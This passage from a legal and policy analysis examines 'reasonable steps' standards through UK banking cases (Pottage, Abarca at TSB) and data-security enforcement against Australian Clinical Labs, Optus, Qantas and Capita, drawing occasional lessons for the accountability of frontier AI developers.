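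Settlements also give a skewed sample, because they describe many procedures that fell short and give very little detail about any that would have passed. Before the SFO offers a DPA like Ultra's, it must be satisfied that it has enough evidence to prosecute, and under its guidance the defence's likely success is an important part of that assessment. If it thinks a company's procedures were probably good enough, it should not bring the case, and the public may never learn what those procedures were.

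## Pottage and Abarca: what was expected of two senior bank managers

The SFO charged none of the people involved in the Ultra Electronics case. In banking, UK regulators can penalise an individual without proving dishonesty. Since March 2016, banks have had to set out in writing what each senior manager is responsible for. If the bank breaks the rules in a manager's area, a regulator can fine the manager for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it.

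Two cases give a fairly good idea of what those steps are. John Pottage, who ran the UK wealth management business of UBS, a Swiss bank, beat the regulator at a tribunal in 2012, under an earlier version of the rules. Carlos Abarca, the chief information officer of TSB, a British retail bank, accepted a fine in 2023 after a move to a new IT system left many customers unable to use their accounts. Both men had relied on assurances from others.

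### The duty of responsibility

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how firms treat customers and markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, regulates how safely banks and insurers are run. Sections 66A and 66B of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* give them matching powers over individuals. Under either section, a person can be guilty of misconduct by breaking the regulator's conduct rules, being knowingly concerned in a breach by the firm, or failing in what regulators call the duty of responsibility.

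The duty of responsibility applies only to senior managers. *Part V Performance of Regulated Activities* of the same Act, as currently worded, requires the regulator to show that the firm broke a relevant requirement and that the manager was responsible at the time for the activity in which it did so. The regulator must also show that the manager did not take the steps that a person in that position "could reasonably be expected to take" to avoid the breach or stop it continuing. Like the bribery offence, this duty has a triggering event, because the regulator has no case against the manager until the firm has broken a rule.

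Senior managers must also follow conduct rules. Senior Manager Conduct Rule 2 imposes nearly the same duty, requiring them to take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business complies with regulatory requirements. As the rule is worded, a manager could break it even if the firm had not yet broken any rule.

The FCA may act against the firm, the individual or both, according to a chapter of its handbook, *DEPP 6.2 Deciding whether to take action*. It may decide not to act against the firm if the firm took all reasonable steps to prevent an individual's breach. For the duty of responsibility, it compares the manager with a competent one in the same position at the same time. The factors it considers include what the manager knew or ought to have known, how carefully he or she considered the information available, and how long he or she had been in the job. A manager who delegated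 a task should have chosen someone capable of doing it and supervised the work.

These factors are more specific than the six principles for bribery because they concern what one person knew and did, but they still leave a great deal to judgement. For example, a manager can learn from them that delegation needs oversight, but not how many questions to ask.

### The burden of proof that Parliament reversed and then restored

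Parliament first enacted a much tougher version of the duty. Under *Part 4 Conduct of persons working in financial services sector* of the Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013, once the regulator had shown a breach by the firm in a senior manager's area, the manager would have been guilty of misconduct unless they satisfied the regulator that they had taken reasonable steps. An individual banker would have been in roughly the same position as a company accused of failing to prevent bribery.

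The idea came from the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, a group of MPs and peers that examined the banks after the financial crisis and the scandal over rigged interest rates. The commission thought senior bankers had escaped blame too easily by saying they did not know about a problem or that a committee had taken the decision. Claiming ignorance helps a manager much less if the manager has to prove they took reasonable steps.

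The reversed burden never took effect. In October 2015 the Treasury announced that it would extend the regime from banks to the rest of the financial sector. That sector includes tens of thousands of mostly small firms, and the Treasury said that applying a reversed burden to all of them would be disproportionate. Critics had also objected that the rule presumed managers guilty. In 2016 Parliament deleted the subsection containing the manager's defence and moved its words about reasonable steps into the list of things the regulator must show. The duty came fully into force in this form on 10 May 2016.

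Andrew Bailey, who then ran the PRA, described the change as one of process and not of substance. The steps a good manager should take are the same whoever bears the burden of proof, but that burden can still decide a case when nobody can establish what the manager asked in a meeting three years ago.

The Treasury's argument about small firms would not help frontier AI developers much, because there are few of them and most are rich. A legislature that wanted to reverse the burden for AI could point out that the UK already reverses it for bribery, even against small companies such as Skansen.

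### Pottage: ten months in a new job

Pottage became chief executive in September 2006. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), which regulated the sector until the FCA and PRA replaced it in 2013, later decided to fine him £100,000. It said he had been too slow to see how serious the weaknesses in the business were. It did not accuse him of personal wrongdoing. It accepted that he had inherited the weaknesses and had taken "a number of steps to improve the control environment", according to The Independent's *UBS executive John Pottage challenges watchdog's £100,000 fine*.

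The FSA argued that Pottage should have assessed the business's controls more thoroughly when he arrived. It also argued that a series of warning signs, taken together, should have led him to order a "systematic overhaul" of the whole control system well before he did so in July 2007. The signs included a breach of the rules on clients' money and a payment fraud, as InvestmentNews' *UBS Wealth Management's U.K. chief failed to act on risk failures* (2011) reported from the hearing.

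Lin and Nye (2012), in *Where the Buck Stops*, describe what Pottage did in those ten months. After breaches and a fraud came to light in October 2006 and January 2007, he took immediate steps to fix them, including hiring an outside firm for a broader review. He also met his heads of risk and compliance to get their opinion. On 30 March 2007, worried that problems kept appearing without warning to management, he brought the heads of compliance, risk management and risk control together to discuss the gaps informally. At the end of July, on the advice of a new head of operations, he ordered the comprehensive review that the FSA thought he should have ordered earlier.

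Pottage took the case to the Upper Tribunal, which hears appeals against the regulator's decisions, and won in April 2012. In *John Pottage v The Financial Services Authority*, the tribunal heard the evidence itself, so its decision is a better test of the standard than a settlement like Ultra's. The tribunal also gave reasons, unlike the jury in Skansen's case.

The tribunal agreed with the FSA that the business had serious flaws. According to the Law Gazette's *Financial services*, a report of the judgment, these included weaknesses in the framework for operational risk, poor management information and gaps in compliance monitoring. The FSA (2009) had also fined UBS itself £8 million for failings in the London branch's wealth management business with overseas clients in 2006 and 2007, a period that includes Pottage's first ten months in the job.

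But the tribunal treated Pottage's conduct as a separate question. Under the FSA's code, a manager was in breach over a failure in their area only if they were personally culpable, meaning that their conduct was deliberate or fell below what was reasonable in all the circumstances.

### Hindsight and the choice of reasonable responses

The tribunal considered what was apparent to Pottage as each of the incidents of 2006 and 2007 happened. It found too little evidence of flaws during his first months to show that he needed to "dig deeper" in challenging his team, or that an overhaul was needed on the scale his July review later called for. With hindsight, the incidents do look like symptoms of one deeper problem, and that review is good evidence that they were.

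The views of Pottage's specialists mattered a lot because he was not a risk expert, and the tribunal did not think his job required him to be one. It said that if the compliance and risk specialists had no material concerns, a chief executive in his position would probably have "no or insufficient information on which to base his own challenge". RPC's *Not so credible deterrence* (2012), which quotes the passage, notes that the tribunal repeatedly mentioned his lack of risk expertise.

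He still could not simply accept whatever they told him. Comsure's *Upper Tribunal unanimously clears John Pottage of misconduct* sums up the standard as "trust but verify", and suggests that for a chief executive, verifying may mean no more than asking the specialists suitable questions. Comsure also infers that a manager who is an expert may have to notice more, because the tribunal remarked that a risk expert in Pottage's place might have had a better focused view of the flaws before July 2007.

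RPC explains that a problem normally has a range of reasonable responses. If the manager's conduct falls within that range, the regulator's case fails, even if the manager could have done more or the response did not work. Pottage could deal with incidents one by one, consulting his specialists about them, or order an overhaul at once. The FSA had to show that the first course was unreasonable, but could not do so.

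This seems the right approach to a manager who faces several defensible options. Without it, a regulator could usually find some further step that would have helped, because after a failure it is clear where to look. Lin and Nye point out that if the FSA had won, the only safe course for anyone taking over a senior job would have been to order a comprehensive review on arrival, even if nothing seemed wrong.

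But the range depends on how long the manager has been in the job. Pottage was new, and the FSA's case was almost entirely about timing. A chief executive facing the same incidents in his fifth year would have found it harder to say that he was still assessing the business.

Part of the ruling says that the FSA failed to establish its case against Pottage, but the tribunal also said that, "put positively", his actions before July 2007 were reasonable steps. Citibank quotes this passage in a guide to senior managers' liability. It suggests that Pottage would probably have won even if the burden of proof had been on him.

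In September 2012 the FSA fined Peter Cummings, who had run corporate lending at the failed bank HBOS, £500,000 and banned him from senior jobs in UK finance. The FSA accepted that many of the weaknesses in his division's controls predated him, and that he had started projects to improve them. It also accepted that nobody could reasonably have foreseen how severe the financial crisis would be. It still penalised him because he had pursued an aggressive growth strategy despite knowing that the controls were weak.

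Cummings did not take his case to the tribunal, so we have only the regulator's view of it. But it is sensible to distinguish him from Pottage, who inherited poor controls and was working on them, while Cummings took on more risk before his were fixed. The weakness of his controls was apparent at the time, even though the severity of the crisis was clear only in hindsight. A frontier developer that released a much more capable model while it knew of gaps in its safeguards would look more like Cummings, even if nobody could have predicted the particular harm that followed.

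### Abarca: a supplier's letter

TSB used to rent its IT systems from Lloyds, its former parent. After the Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015, TSB decided to move its 5.2 million customers to a new version of Sabadell's platform. Sabadell's IT subsidiary, SABIS, would build, test and run the platform. Abarca had been SABIS's chief executive in Spain before he joined TSB in October 2015. At TSB he was accountable for the migration and the relationship with SABIS.

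According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2023), SABIS depended heavily on 85 suppliers of its own, with which TSB had no contracts. In October 2017 a report to TSB's board warned that the bank still could not understand the risks in this supply chain, and SABIS acknowledged that TSB might not be able to see enough of it. Some services, such as cash machines and the mobile app, had already moved to the new platform and were having problems. A report that Abarca helped to write that month found that testing had missed the defects behind some of the incidents, and that SABIS had been too slow to recover from these incidents.

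TSB postponed the main migration from November 2017, and the PRA credits Abarca with a large part in that decision. The new plan soon fell behind as well. By April 2018 TSB was collecting its final assurances very close to the date it needed them.

| April 2018 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 | SABIS asks its four critical suppliers to confirm that they are ready |
| 5 | SABIS writes to Abarca with three of the four confirmations and some tests unfinished |
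| 10 | The fourth supplier confirms, on the day TSB's board meets to discuss giving up its fallback option |
| 12 | TSB gives Lloyds formal notice, which ends the fallback option |
| 17 | The remaining tests finish, and Abarca signs a statement that SABIS is ready |
| 18 | The board considers a 972-page memo recommending the migration |
| 20–22 | TSB migrates |

The letter of 5 April was the main assurance. In it, SABIS wrote of the unfinished tests that "we feel comfortable that we will not find any cause for concern". It said three critical suppliers were confident their infrastructure was fit for purpose, and that it expected no difficulty with the fourth. The PRA said these confirmations were, to some extent, "forward looking statements of good intention or expectations". All but one also came with caveats about tasks or tests still to be done.

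Abarca then vouched for SABIS in one paragraph of his statement to the board. He wrote that SABIS had told him it would have met its obligations by the migration, and added, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." He did not attach the letter. TSB had put a copy in its electronic data room for evidence, but not in the board's papers, so directors who read only those papers would not have seen the caveats.

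The data itself moved successfully, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, and the problems affected all 550 branches. The PRA counted 1.9 million affected customers and said that TSB took until December 2018 to resolve the disruption fully. Going back to the Lloyds system was practically impossible.

### What Abarca should have asked

The PRA criticised Abarca for accepting SABIS's letter without enough investigation or challenge, and for not making sure that TSB reassessed SABIS after the earlier problems. Its findings translate fairly directly into questions he could have put to SABIS before he signed:

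- Have you finished the outstanding tests, and what were the results?
- Did you check your suppliers' statements, or did you only collect them?
- How do you test and monitor those suppliers yourselves?
- Since the services you already run for us have had failures, why should we think you can run the rest?

None of these needed unusual foresight. The letter disclosed that tests were incomplete, and Abarca had almost two weeks to ask for an updated one. A report with his name on it described the failures of the early services. He would therefore have had a weak argument that he was being judged with hindsight, although he could fairly have said that nobody knew the migration would fail as badly as it did.

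He could also point to TSB's elaborate system of assurance, which included a grid of questions with supporting evidence for every part of the programme, independent opinions from its risk and audit teams, and more than 40 reports from outside consultants. The contracts with SABIS's suppliers followed the PRA's outsourcing rules. The PRA did not think any of this made up for the missing questions. It said a bank's oversight in practice must match its contracts, and that senior managers "cannot outsource their responsibilities".

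The PRA concluded that Abarca's conduct fell outside "the range of reasonable responses" for a chief information officer in his position, which is the language of the Pottage case. Conduct Rule 2, which the PRA applied to Abarca, also closely follows the principle that the FSA accused Pottage of breaking. The two outcomes therefore depend mostly on the facts of each case.

Pottage was a generalist who asked his own risk specialists, and they did not raise material concerns. Abarca was TSB's most senior technology executive and had once run the supplier. He was reassured about the supplier's readiness by its own staff, who wrote in the same letter that the work was unfinished. He was also vouching for a step that TSB could not reverse, whereas Pottage could order his overhaul a few months later, probably without much harm. A company can also rely too heavily on a security contractor, as Australian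 Clinical Labs did before a data breach in 2022.

Most of these differences would count against an executive at a frontier developer, who is likely to be a technical specialist and may have to decide whether to release model weights that the company cannot recall. An outside tester's report that a model seems safe, with some evaluations still running, would be similar to SABIS's letter.

The Abarca case is a limited guide to what is reasonable. He settled in return for a 30% discount on his fine, so no tribunal tested the PRA's view. It is also unclear how much his failure to ask those questions affected customers. The PRA traced the technical problems mainly to configuration, capacity and coding. It found that Abarca's failings contributed significantly to the disruption, but it did not explain how a second letter would have uncovered those faults. SABIS's remaining tests finished before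 the migration, so an updated letter might have expressed just as much confidence as the first.

This matters less because the rule, as worded, does not require proof that the missing step would have worked. A manager has to make reasonable enquiries whether or not they would have revealed anything.

### How often regulators use these powers

Enforcement has been slow. The Abarca fine was the first for a breach of the Senior Manager Conduct Rules, according to Doyle Clayton's *PRA fines the former Chief Information Officer of TSB Bank*, and it came seven years after the regime began. The regulators had fined Jes Staley, then the chief executive of Barclays, in 2018, but for trying to identify a whistleblower, not for how he supervised others. Even in the Abarca case, the PRA relied on Conduct Rule 2 rather than the statutory duty of responsibility.

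On 27 April 2022 the FCA had 47 open investigations into senior managers and 16 into other individuals under the regime, according to Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime*. Macfarlanes expected more fines within a year or two. But open investigations are weak evidence of wrongdoing, because regulators close many of them without taking action.

A low number of fines could mean that managers have become more careful or that these cases are hard to prove. Pottage's win probably made regulators more selective, although City A.M.'s *FSA loses case against senior UBS banker* reported that the FSA said at the time it was undeterred.

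The government has since tried to reduce the cost of the regime. In July 2025 the Treasury proposed cutting the number of senior roles that need a regulator's approval in advance. Under the certification regime, firms also check each year that less senior staff are fit for their jobs. The Treasury proposed taking this regime out of the statute so that regulators could replace it with something simpler. The FCA and PRA proposed smaller changes they could make themselves, such as giving firms more time to apply for approval when a senior manager leaves unexpectedly. These proposals are mainly about appointments and administration. They would leave senior managers personally responsible for their areas and would not change the test that Pottage passed.

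### What personal accountability adds

A fine on a company falls mainly on its shareholders, who may have had no say in the decision. The PRA fined TSB £18.9 million, after a discount, for poorly managing the outsourcing in the migration. It fined Abarca £81,620, a little over five weeks' pay. The PRA started from 15% of his annual income of about £777,000, then applied a discount. His fine was small compared with the damage, and the PRA made no finding that he had been dishonest or reckless. For most executives, being publicly named in such a finding is probably a greater deterrent than the fine.

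Naming an accountable executive may be more useful before something goes wrong than afterwards. Because TSB had recorded that Abarca was responsible for SABIS, it was clear that he had to question SABIS's letter. In a large organisation, each person who sees such a letter can easily assume that somebody else has checked it, as may have happened with Ultra's missing approval forms. A law requiring frontier developers to name an accountable executive could address the same problem.

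Personal accountability can also distinguish a bad organisation from a manager who was trying to improve it, as when UBS was penalised for its failings but Pottage was not. If managers were blamed simply for being in charge, it would be harder to recruit anyone to fix a troubled business, and the people most willing to take the job might be those least aware of the business's problems.

In *Be very afraid of the 'fright factor'*, the lawyers Tom Custance and Deepak Arora argued that pursuing executives such as Pottage for compliance failures on their watch would do more harm than good. One likely consequence is defensive record-keeping, where managers spend their time creating evidence that they were careful. Comsure's advice after the Pottage case shows the temptation to do this. It recommended that new chief executives document a detailed assessment within two or three months, and that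 firms find ways to record in their minutes how long and how prominently a committee had discussed risk. It also suggested that managers who wanted to avoid scrutiny altogether should aim for a higher standard than the tribunal required.

Some of this record-keeping is worthwhile. A new chief executive who writes down the main risks may well understand them better, and having so few records hurt Skansen at trial. But the length of a discussion in the minutes is a poor guide to whether anyone learned from it, and a manager who fears a fine has a reason to record it at length even if nobody did.

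TSB already had many documents. Its business heads each signed a statement that their function was ready, and the statements were identical except for an extra paragraph on SABIS in Abarca's. The PRA still penalised Abarca for what he had failed to find out, which gives managers some reason to do more than collect documents. A nervous manager could still respond by only adding to the paperwork, for example by asking the supplier for a second letter.

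## Australian Clinical Labs: a court defines reasonable steps for data security

Like Abarca, who trusted a supplier's letter, Australian Clinical Labs (ACL) relied on an outside firm. ACL, one of Australia's largest private pathology businesses, trusted a security contractor that wrongly thought hackers had taken no data. The hackers had copied 86 gigabytes, including personal information on more than 223,000 people, and later published it on the dark web. On 8 October 2025 the Federal Court of Australia ordered ACL to pay A$5.8 million, the first civil penalty under the country's Privacy Act.

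According to MinterEllison's *Landmark decision*, the Act had been in force for 37 years, but no court had interpreted the duty at the centre of the case. Halley (2025) explains in *Australian Information Commissioner v Australian Clinical Labs Limited (No 2)* that organisations must take "such steps as are reasonable in the circumstances" to stop anyone from seeing, changing or releasing personal information without permission. This is a positive duty, like the one on senior bank managers, and it applies whether or not there has been an attack.

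### The attack on Medlab

ACL bought the assets of a smaller company, Medlab Pathology, on 19 December 2021. Medlab's work included fertility assessments, prenatal genetic tests and tests for sexually transmitted infections, so its records were very sensitive. ACL planned to move Medlab's systems into its own network, or retire them, by the end of June 2022.

Until then, the old systems stayed in use, and their security was weak. One server ran a version of Windows that Microsoft had stopped supporting almost two years before the purchase. Medlab did not encrypt its files. Its firewalls kept logs of only the last hour of activity, and its antivirus software did not prevent or detect someone uploading data from the server to the internet.

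Hackers known as the Quantum Group attacked on or shortly before 25 February 2022, about ten weeks after the purchase, and threatened to publish data within 48 hours. ACL called in StickmanCyber, a security firm it had used for a year. That night StickmanCyber advised that the threat was "merely a scare tactic" and suggested that ACL prepare a statement saying it had lost no data. By 21 March ACL had decided that it had no breach to report.

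Four days later the Australian Cyber Security Centre, a government agency, warned ACL that Medlab might be the victim of a ransomware attack. ACL's chief information officer replied the same day that the company did not believe anyone had taken data, and soon told the board much the same. The stolen data was on the dark web by 16 June.

### What "reasonable steps" means

Halley held that the standard is objective, as it is for the bribery defence, and he read "circumstances" broadly. They could include the sensitivity of the information, the harm its disclosure could do, the organisation's size and sophistication, the security threats in its environment, and any earlier threats or attacks against it.

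With no earlier rulings on this duty, he drew on cases about other laws that require reasonable steps, mostly duties on financial firms. He took six propositions from them:

- What is reasonable differs with the complexity of the business and its internal procedures.
- A company cannot meet the duty simply by delegating it to someone else and doing nothing more.
- The court considers the full framework of systems, policies and procedures.
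- The company does not have to find and take the optimal steps.
- It does not have to take every reasonable step, or identify all the possible ones. There is no "one true path", and what matters is whether the steps it took were reasonable in their totality.
- The yardstick is the behaviour expected of a reasonable person in the company's position.

So a company does not lose merely because an expert can name another step it might have taken. The tribunal in Pottage's case similarly allowed for a range of reasonable responses. But one excellent control will not make up for poor ones, because the court assesses all the controls together.

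Halley's list of circumstances does not include cost. The items are examples, so a court could still consider cost, but his judgment gives no guidance on how much a company has to spend.

### Inherited systems and untested plans

ACL's size and business counted against it. It had revenue of almost A$1 billion in the year of the attack, held a large volume of health data, and knew it faced a high risk of cyberattack.

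ACL had also missed some of the weaknesses in Medlab's systems before buying them, and it was slow to find them afterwards. The court declared ACL in breach from the day of the purchase. That looks harsher than the treatment of Pottage, who also took over weak controls and had ten months to work on them. The difference is partly because the law judges a company and a new manager separately, as it did UBS and Pottage. ACL also accepted the start date, so nobody argued about how long a careful buyer needs to fix what it has bought. A frontier developer that acquired a smaller AI company with poor security should probably not count on a grace period.

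ACL's playbooks for responding to cyberattacks did not clearly define who should do what, and they recommended steps for technologies that Medlab's systems did not use. ACL had not adequately tested its response processes since the purchase. When the attack came, it initially put Medlab's IT team leader in charge. She had no formal background in cybersecurity and no training in responding to an attack, and she first saw the playbooks when ACL's head of technical services gave them to her that February.

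Medlab also lacked more ordinary protections. Staff could connect to its network remotely without multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and nothing stopped unapproved programs from running on its computers. Halley listed ten deficiencies in ACL's ability to detect and respond to an attack. He did not rank them or find that fixing any one would have kept the hackers out. He did not need to, because the duty concerns the steps a company takes rather than the outcome.

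### Slow assessment and slow reporting

After the attack, ACL broke two further duties. An organisation that has reasonable grounds to suspect a serious data breach must assess it properly and take all reasonable steps to finish the assessment within 30 days. Halley found that ACL had such grounds by 2 March, regardless of what StickmanCyber was telling it.

StickmanCyber's assessment was thin. The company monitored only 3 of the at least 127 computers hit by the ransomware. It did not look into how the Quantum Group usually operated, which could have shown whether data theft was likely. It reviewed a single firewall log, about four hours after someone first downloaded the ransom demand. The firewalls kept only an hour of activity, so any record of the theft had probably gone by then.

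Halley found it unreasonable for ACL to rely on StickmanCyber's work alone because ACL knew how limited that work was. StickmanCyber had monitored about 2% of the machines, so ACL had obvious reason to ask how it could know that no data had left. A company that hires a competent specialist and has no reason to doubt the work would have a better argument, as Pottage did with his heads of risk and compliance.

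The other duty is to notify the regulator as soon as practicable once there are reasonable grounds to believe that a serious breach has happened. On 16 June the Australian Cyber Security Centre told ACL that Medlab's data was online, and that afternoon ACL's head of technical services wrote that the company probably had to report it. ACL reported it 24 days later, after a law firm had initially reviewed the data. ACL admitted that two or three days would have been enough. Halley pointed out that the notice needs to include very little, mainly a description of the breach, the kinds of information involved and advice for the people affected.

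| Breach | Penalty | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to take reasonable steps to protect the data | A$4.2 million | A$495 billion |
| Failing to assess the suspected breach properly and in time | A$0.8 million | A$2.2 million |
| Failing to notify the regulator as soon as practicable | A$0.8 million | A$2.2 million |

The first maximum is so high because Halley counted a separate contravention for each of the 223,000 people. The penalty for that breach works out at about A$19 a person. Halley said the seriousness of the conduct alone would suggest that the A$5.8 million total was too low. He accepted it partly because ACL had not acted deliberately, had co-operated, and in July 2021, months before the attack, had approved a programme to improve its security. As with Ultra's reforms, the programme helped reduce the penalty but did not excuse the breach.

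Skansen's case suggested that a company might do better to keep quiet than to report itself. Making late reporting a separate breach partly solves this problem, because keeping quiet then carries a penalty too. But a report still gives the regulator evidence of poor security, so a company has a reason to persuade itself that an incident was harmless.

### What the agreement left untested

ACL and the regulator agreed on the facts and the penalty before the hearing. Halley still had to decide for himself whether ACL had broken the law, but he could rely on the agreed statement, and nobody offered a rival account. In a contested case, ACL might have argued that six months was a normal time to absorb another company's systems, or that a pathology business is entitled to believe its security firm. It could easily have lost both arguments, but a ruling on either would have been more useful to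 other companies than a list of admitted failings.

The case also narrowed before judgment. When the regulator sued in November 2023, it alleged that ACL had failed to protect data from May 2021 onwards, well before ACL bought Medlab. The breach ACL admitted began with that purchase and concerned only certain Medlab servers. The court therefore did not decide whether ACL's own network would have passed the test.

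The six propositions are better supported than the findings of fact because they come from earlier judgments. But ACL had no reason to argue that rules developed mainly for financial firms are poorly suited to data security.

### Optus and Qantas

The regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), has since applied the test to a company that contested the case. Its *Commissioner Initiated Investigation into Singtel Optus Pty Ltd Determination*, signed in March 2026, quotes all six propositions. Optus, Australia's second-largest telecoms provider, asked customers who switched to it whether they wanted to stay out of the White Pages, the public phone directory. Between 2015 and 2019, the directory kept listing more than 40,000 customers who had said yes, which could endanger anyone hiding from a violent partner.

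Optus had assumed that each customer's previous provider would get the directory entry removed. Carly Kind, the Privacy Commissioner, accepted that this assumption was logical and that Optus got entries removed for customers who left it. But she found no evidence that Optus had asked the other providers or checked the directory. Optus also spent three years emailing urgent changes to an address that the directory's publisher did not know existed.

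Kind put most weight on how long Optus had known about the risk. The consultancy Accenture had reported gaps in its processes in July 2015, and Optus told the regulator it would carry out the recommendations by the end of that year. It did not appoint a senior person to look after the directory data until October 2021. Optus argued that its errors were few compared with the roughly 912,500 changes it had sent in 2018 alone. Kind answered that this overlooked the potentially serious effect on each person. An AI developer might get the same reply if it defended itself by saying that only a tiny share of its model's billions of answers were harmful.

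Kind's decision usefully develops Halley's test by asking whether the steps, taken together, were commensurate with the risk. She also states that the regulator can find a breach without showing that any information got out. More debatably, she treated a later fix as evidence about the earlier period. Optus has supplied a daily list of all its unlisted numbers since 2020, which suggested to her that the burden was not excessive. That inference is fair for a daily file, but after a scandal companies often accept burdens that would have seemed unreasonable before it. The decision carries less authority than a judgment, and Optus could ask a tribunal to review it.

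Qantas is a rare example of a company whose precautions a regulator thought were probably good enough. In June 2025, a caller posing as Qantas IT support tricked an agent at a contractor's overseas call centre into connecting the customer database to a data extraction tool. The breach affected about 5.12 million Australians. After almost a year of inquiries, the OAIC's *Report into preliminary inquiries of Qantas* found no likelihood that the airline had failed to take reasonable steps.

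Qantas had assessed the contractor before hiring it and audited it regularly afterwards. It tracked whether the agents completed their security training and limited them to the customer information they needed for work. The attack happened on a Saturday, and Qantas froze the account on Monday, the same day a staff member noticed unusual login alerts. Response time was also a factor in the UK regulator's case against the outsourcing company Capita.

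The OAIC thought standard training would probably not have stopped the attack, because it mostly teaches staff to protect their passwords. A default setting in the database software had let the agent authorise the connection. The supplier has since changed that setting for all its customers, and a court might have asked whether Qantas could have changed it earlier. The report also includes the time and cost of a security measure in the relevant circumstances. It makes no formal finding, and the OAIC says it could still open an investigation.

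### The cases still to come

Two larger cases could produce a contested judgment. MinterEllison notes that the OAIC has sued Optus and the health insurer Medibank over separate data breaches in 2022 that each affected more than 9.5 million people. Nicholson (2026), in *Data Privacy And Information Security*, reports that the court will not hear the Optus case until 2027. The court had ordered Medibank and the OAIC to finish mediation by 30 September 2026, and a settlement would leave the standard untested in that case too. The OAIC's allegations against Medibank include a lack of multi-factor authentication for remote access and poor monitoring of privileged accounts. Nicholson would be surprised if a court did not uphold such steps as reasonable, since voluntary standards already recommend many of them.

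In 2026, an appeal court ruled that Medibank could not withhold outside reports about the attack as privileged legal material, according to Dundas Lawyers' *Lawyers for litigation*. The ruling does not change the reasonable-steps test, but it makes it more likely that a company's own post-mortem will become evidence against it, much as Accenture's report did for Optus.

Amendments that became law in December 2024 expressly include technical and organisational measures among the reasonable steps, which brings the Australian rule closer to UK and EU law. ACL's old server and untrained team leader would have counted against it under both the previous wording and the new one.

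## Capita: a regulator measures security against industry standards

In the Australian case, Halley had to decide for himself which circumstances counted. UK data protection law lists the main ones, and its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), applied them at length to Capita, an outsourcing group with annual revenue of £2.4 billion. Hackers stole personal information about 6.6 million people from Capita in March 2023, and the ICO fined it £14 million in October 2025. The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) is more informative than most settled cases because it records many of Capita's objections and the ICO's answers.

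### The legal test

Article 5(1)(f) of the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, requires "appropriate security" for personal data. The ICO applied it to the parent company, Capita plc, as a controller, an organisation that decides why and how to use the data. Article 32 covers controllers as well as processors, which handle data on someone else's behalf. Capita's pensions subsidiary was a processor for more than 600 pension schemes.

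Under Article 32, an organisation must have technical and organisational measures that give "a level of security appropriate to the risk". To decide what is appropriate, it must take into account:

- the state of the art, meaning the protections that are available;
- the cost of putting them in place;
- the nature, scope, context and purposes of its work with the data;
- how likely people are to suffer harm, and how severe the harm could be.

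Unlike Halley's list, Article 32's list expressly includes cost. Article 32 also requires companies, where appropriate, to test regularly whether their measures work, so a company can fail to comply by not checking its own security.

The article does not specify how to weigh these factors. An expensive control might be unnecessary for a small firm's mailing list but essential for millions of pension records. The ICO accepts that it must judge for itself what is "appropriate" in each case.

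### An alert that waited 58 hours

The attack began at 7:52 am on 22 March 2023, when an employee's device downloaded a malicious file. Capita's software raised a high-priority alert within ten minutes. Shortly after noon, the attacker was using an administrator account with wide powers over the network. Capita isolated the device on the evening of 24 March, 58 hours after the alert, although its target was one hour.

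By then, isolating one device was not enough because the attacker had access elsewhere in the network. The attacker stole nearly a terabyte of data on 29 and 30 March, and then locked Capita's systems with ransomware.

The ICO found that Capita would probably have prevented the theft if it had dealt with the alert within an hour, or even within four. The timeline supports this finding, because the attacker needed more than four hours to reach the administrator account. Halley made no such finding against ACL.

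Capita replied that its software had automatically stopped the malicious process, and that its security team was facing an unusual number of alerts. The ICO answered that the process had already run long enough to let the attacker in, and that only a person could isolate the device. High-priority alerts had reached twice their recent average, but Capita had met its target even less often in December and January, when it had fewer alerts.

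The team often had only one analyst on a shift. Senior managers knew it was struggling, and in January 2023 they had approved a plan to improve it. As with ACL's security programme, a plan that had not yet fixed the problem did not excuse the breach.

### A weakness in three reports

The attacker could move so freely because of a weakness that Capita had already found in parts of its network. In the year to March 2023, Capita ran 139 penetration tests, in which authorised testers simulate an attack. The testers warned in reports in August 2022, January 2023 and February 2023 that an intruder who took over one machine might be able to gain an administrator's powers. On 22 March, the day the attack began, Capita fixed the problem identified in the January report, but the one in the February report was still open.

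"Three warnings" slightly overstates the problem, because the February report was a retest of the work reported in August, so the three reports covered two parts of the business. No tester had warned Capita about the systems from which the hackers stole the data, but this was because Capita had not tested them properly. In its notice, the ICO said it had found no evidence that Capita had ever run a penetration test on them, although its press statement, *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025), says they had one when they were first commissioned.

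Capita said its business was too "federated" for anyone to analyse all the test reports together. This was a weak excuse, because its own policy required staff to send every report to a central security office, which was supposed to record the weaknesses and follow up the repairs.

The ICO accepted that Capita could not test every system, but said Capita should have tested those holding large amounts of personal data, especially sensitive data, or applied the lessons from tests elsewhere. Capita had done neither, and its criteria for choosing which systems to test did not include the sensitivity of the data.

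The tribunal did not blame Pottage, who was new and not a risk expert, for failing to connect separate warning signs sooner. It is fair to expect more of a large company with a security office whose job includes connecting such signs.

### Where the ICO found its standards

The ICO decided what Capita should have done by looking at published security frameworks, what other companies offered and what Capita had told its own staff to do.

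| Source of the standard | What it called for | What Capita did |
|---|---|---|
| National Cyber Security Centre guidance, 2018 | Tiers of administrator accounts, so that an intruder who takes over a minor one cannot control everything | Had no tiers |
| ISO 27001, an international security standard | Timely action on technical weaknesses, with high-risk systems first | Left a weakness reported in August 2022 unfixed until the attack |
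| Capita's own target | A response to 95% of high-priority alerts within an hour | Met the target for fewer than 30% of them in each month from November 2022 |
| Targets of 16 other security services | A response in 15 minutes to four hours, with an average of just over one hour | Took 58 hours to isolate the device |
| Industry studies | Typically three analysts on a shift | Often had one |
| Capita's own policy on test reports | A central office to record weaknesses and track repairs | Left business units to manage their own tests |

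Most of the outside frameworks are voluntary, and the ICO did not treat every recommendation in them as compulsory. It acknowledged several ways to stop an intruder moving through a network, but faulted Capita for having neither tiered accounts nor anything equivalent. A company can therefore depart from a well-known standard if it has another measure that serves the same purpose.

The frameworks were less useful on response times. Under them, a company should respond "quickly" or "in a timely manner", but none sets a limit in hours. The ICO therefore used Capita's own target.

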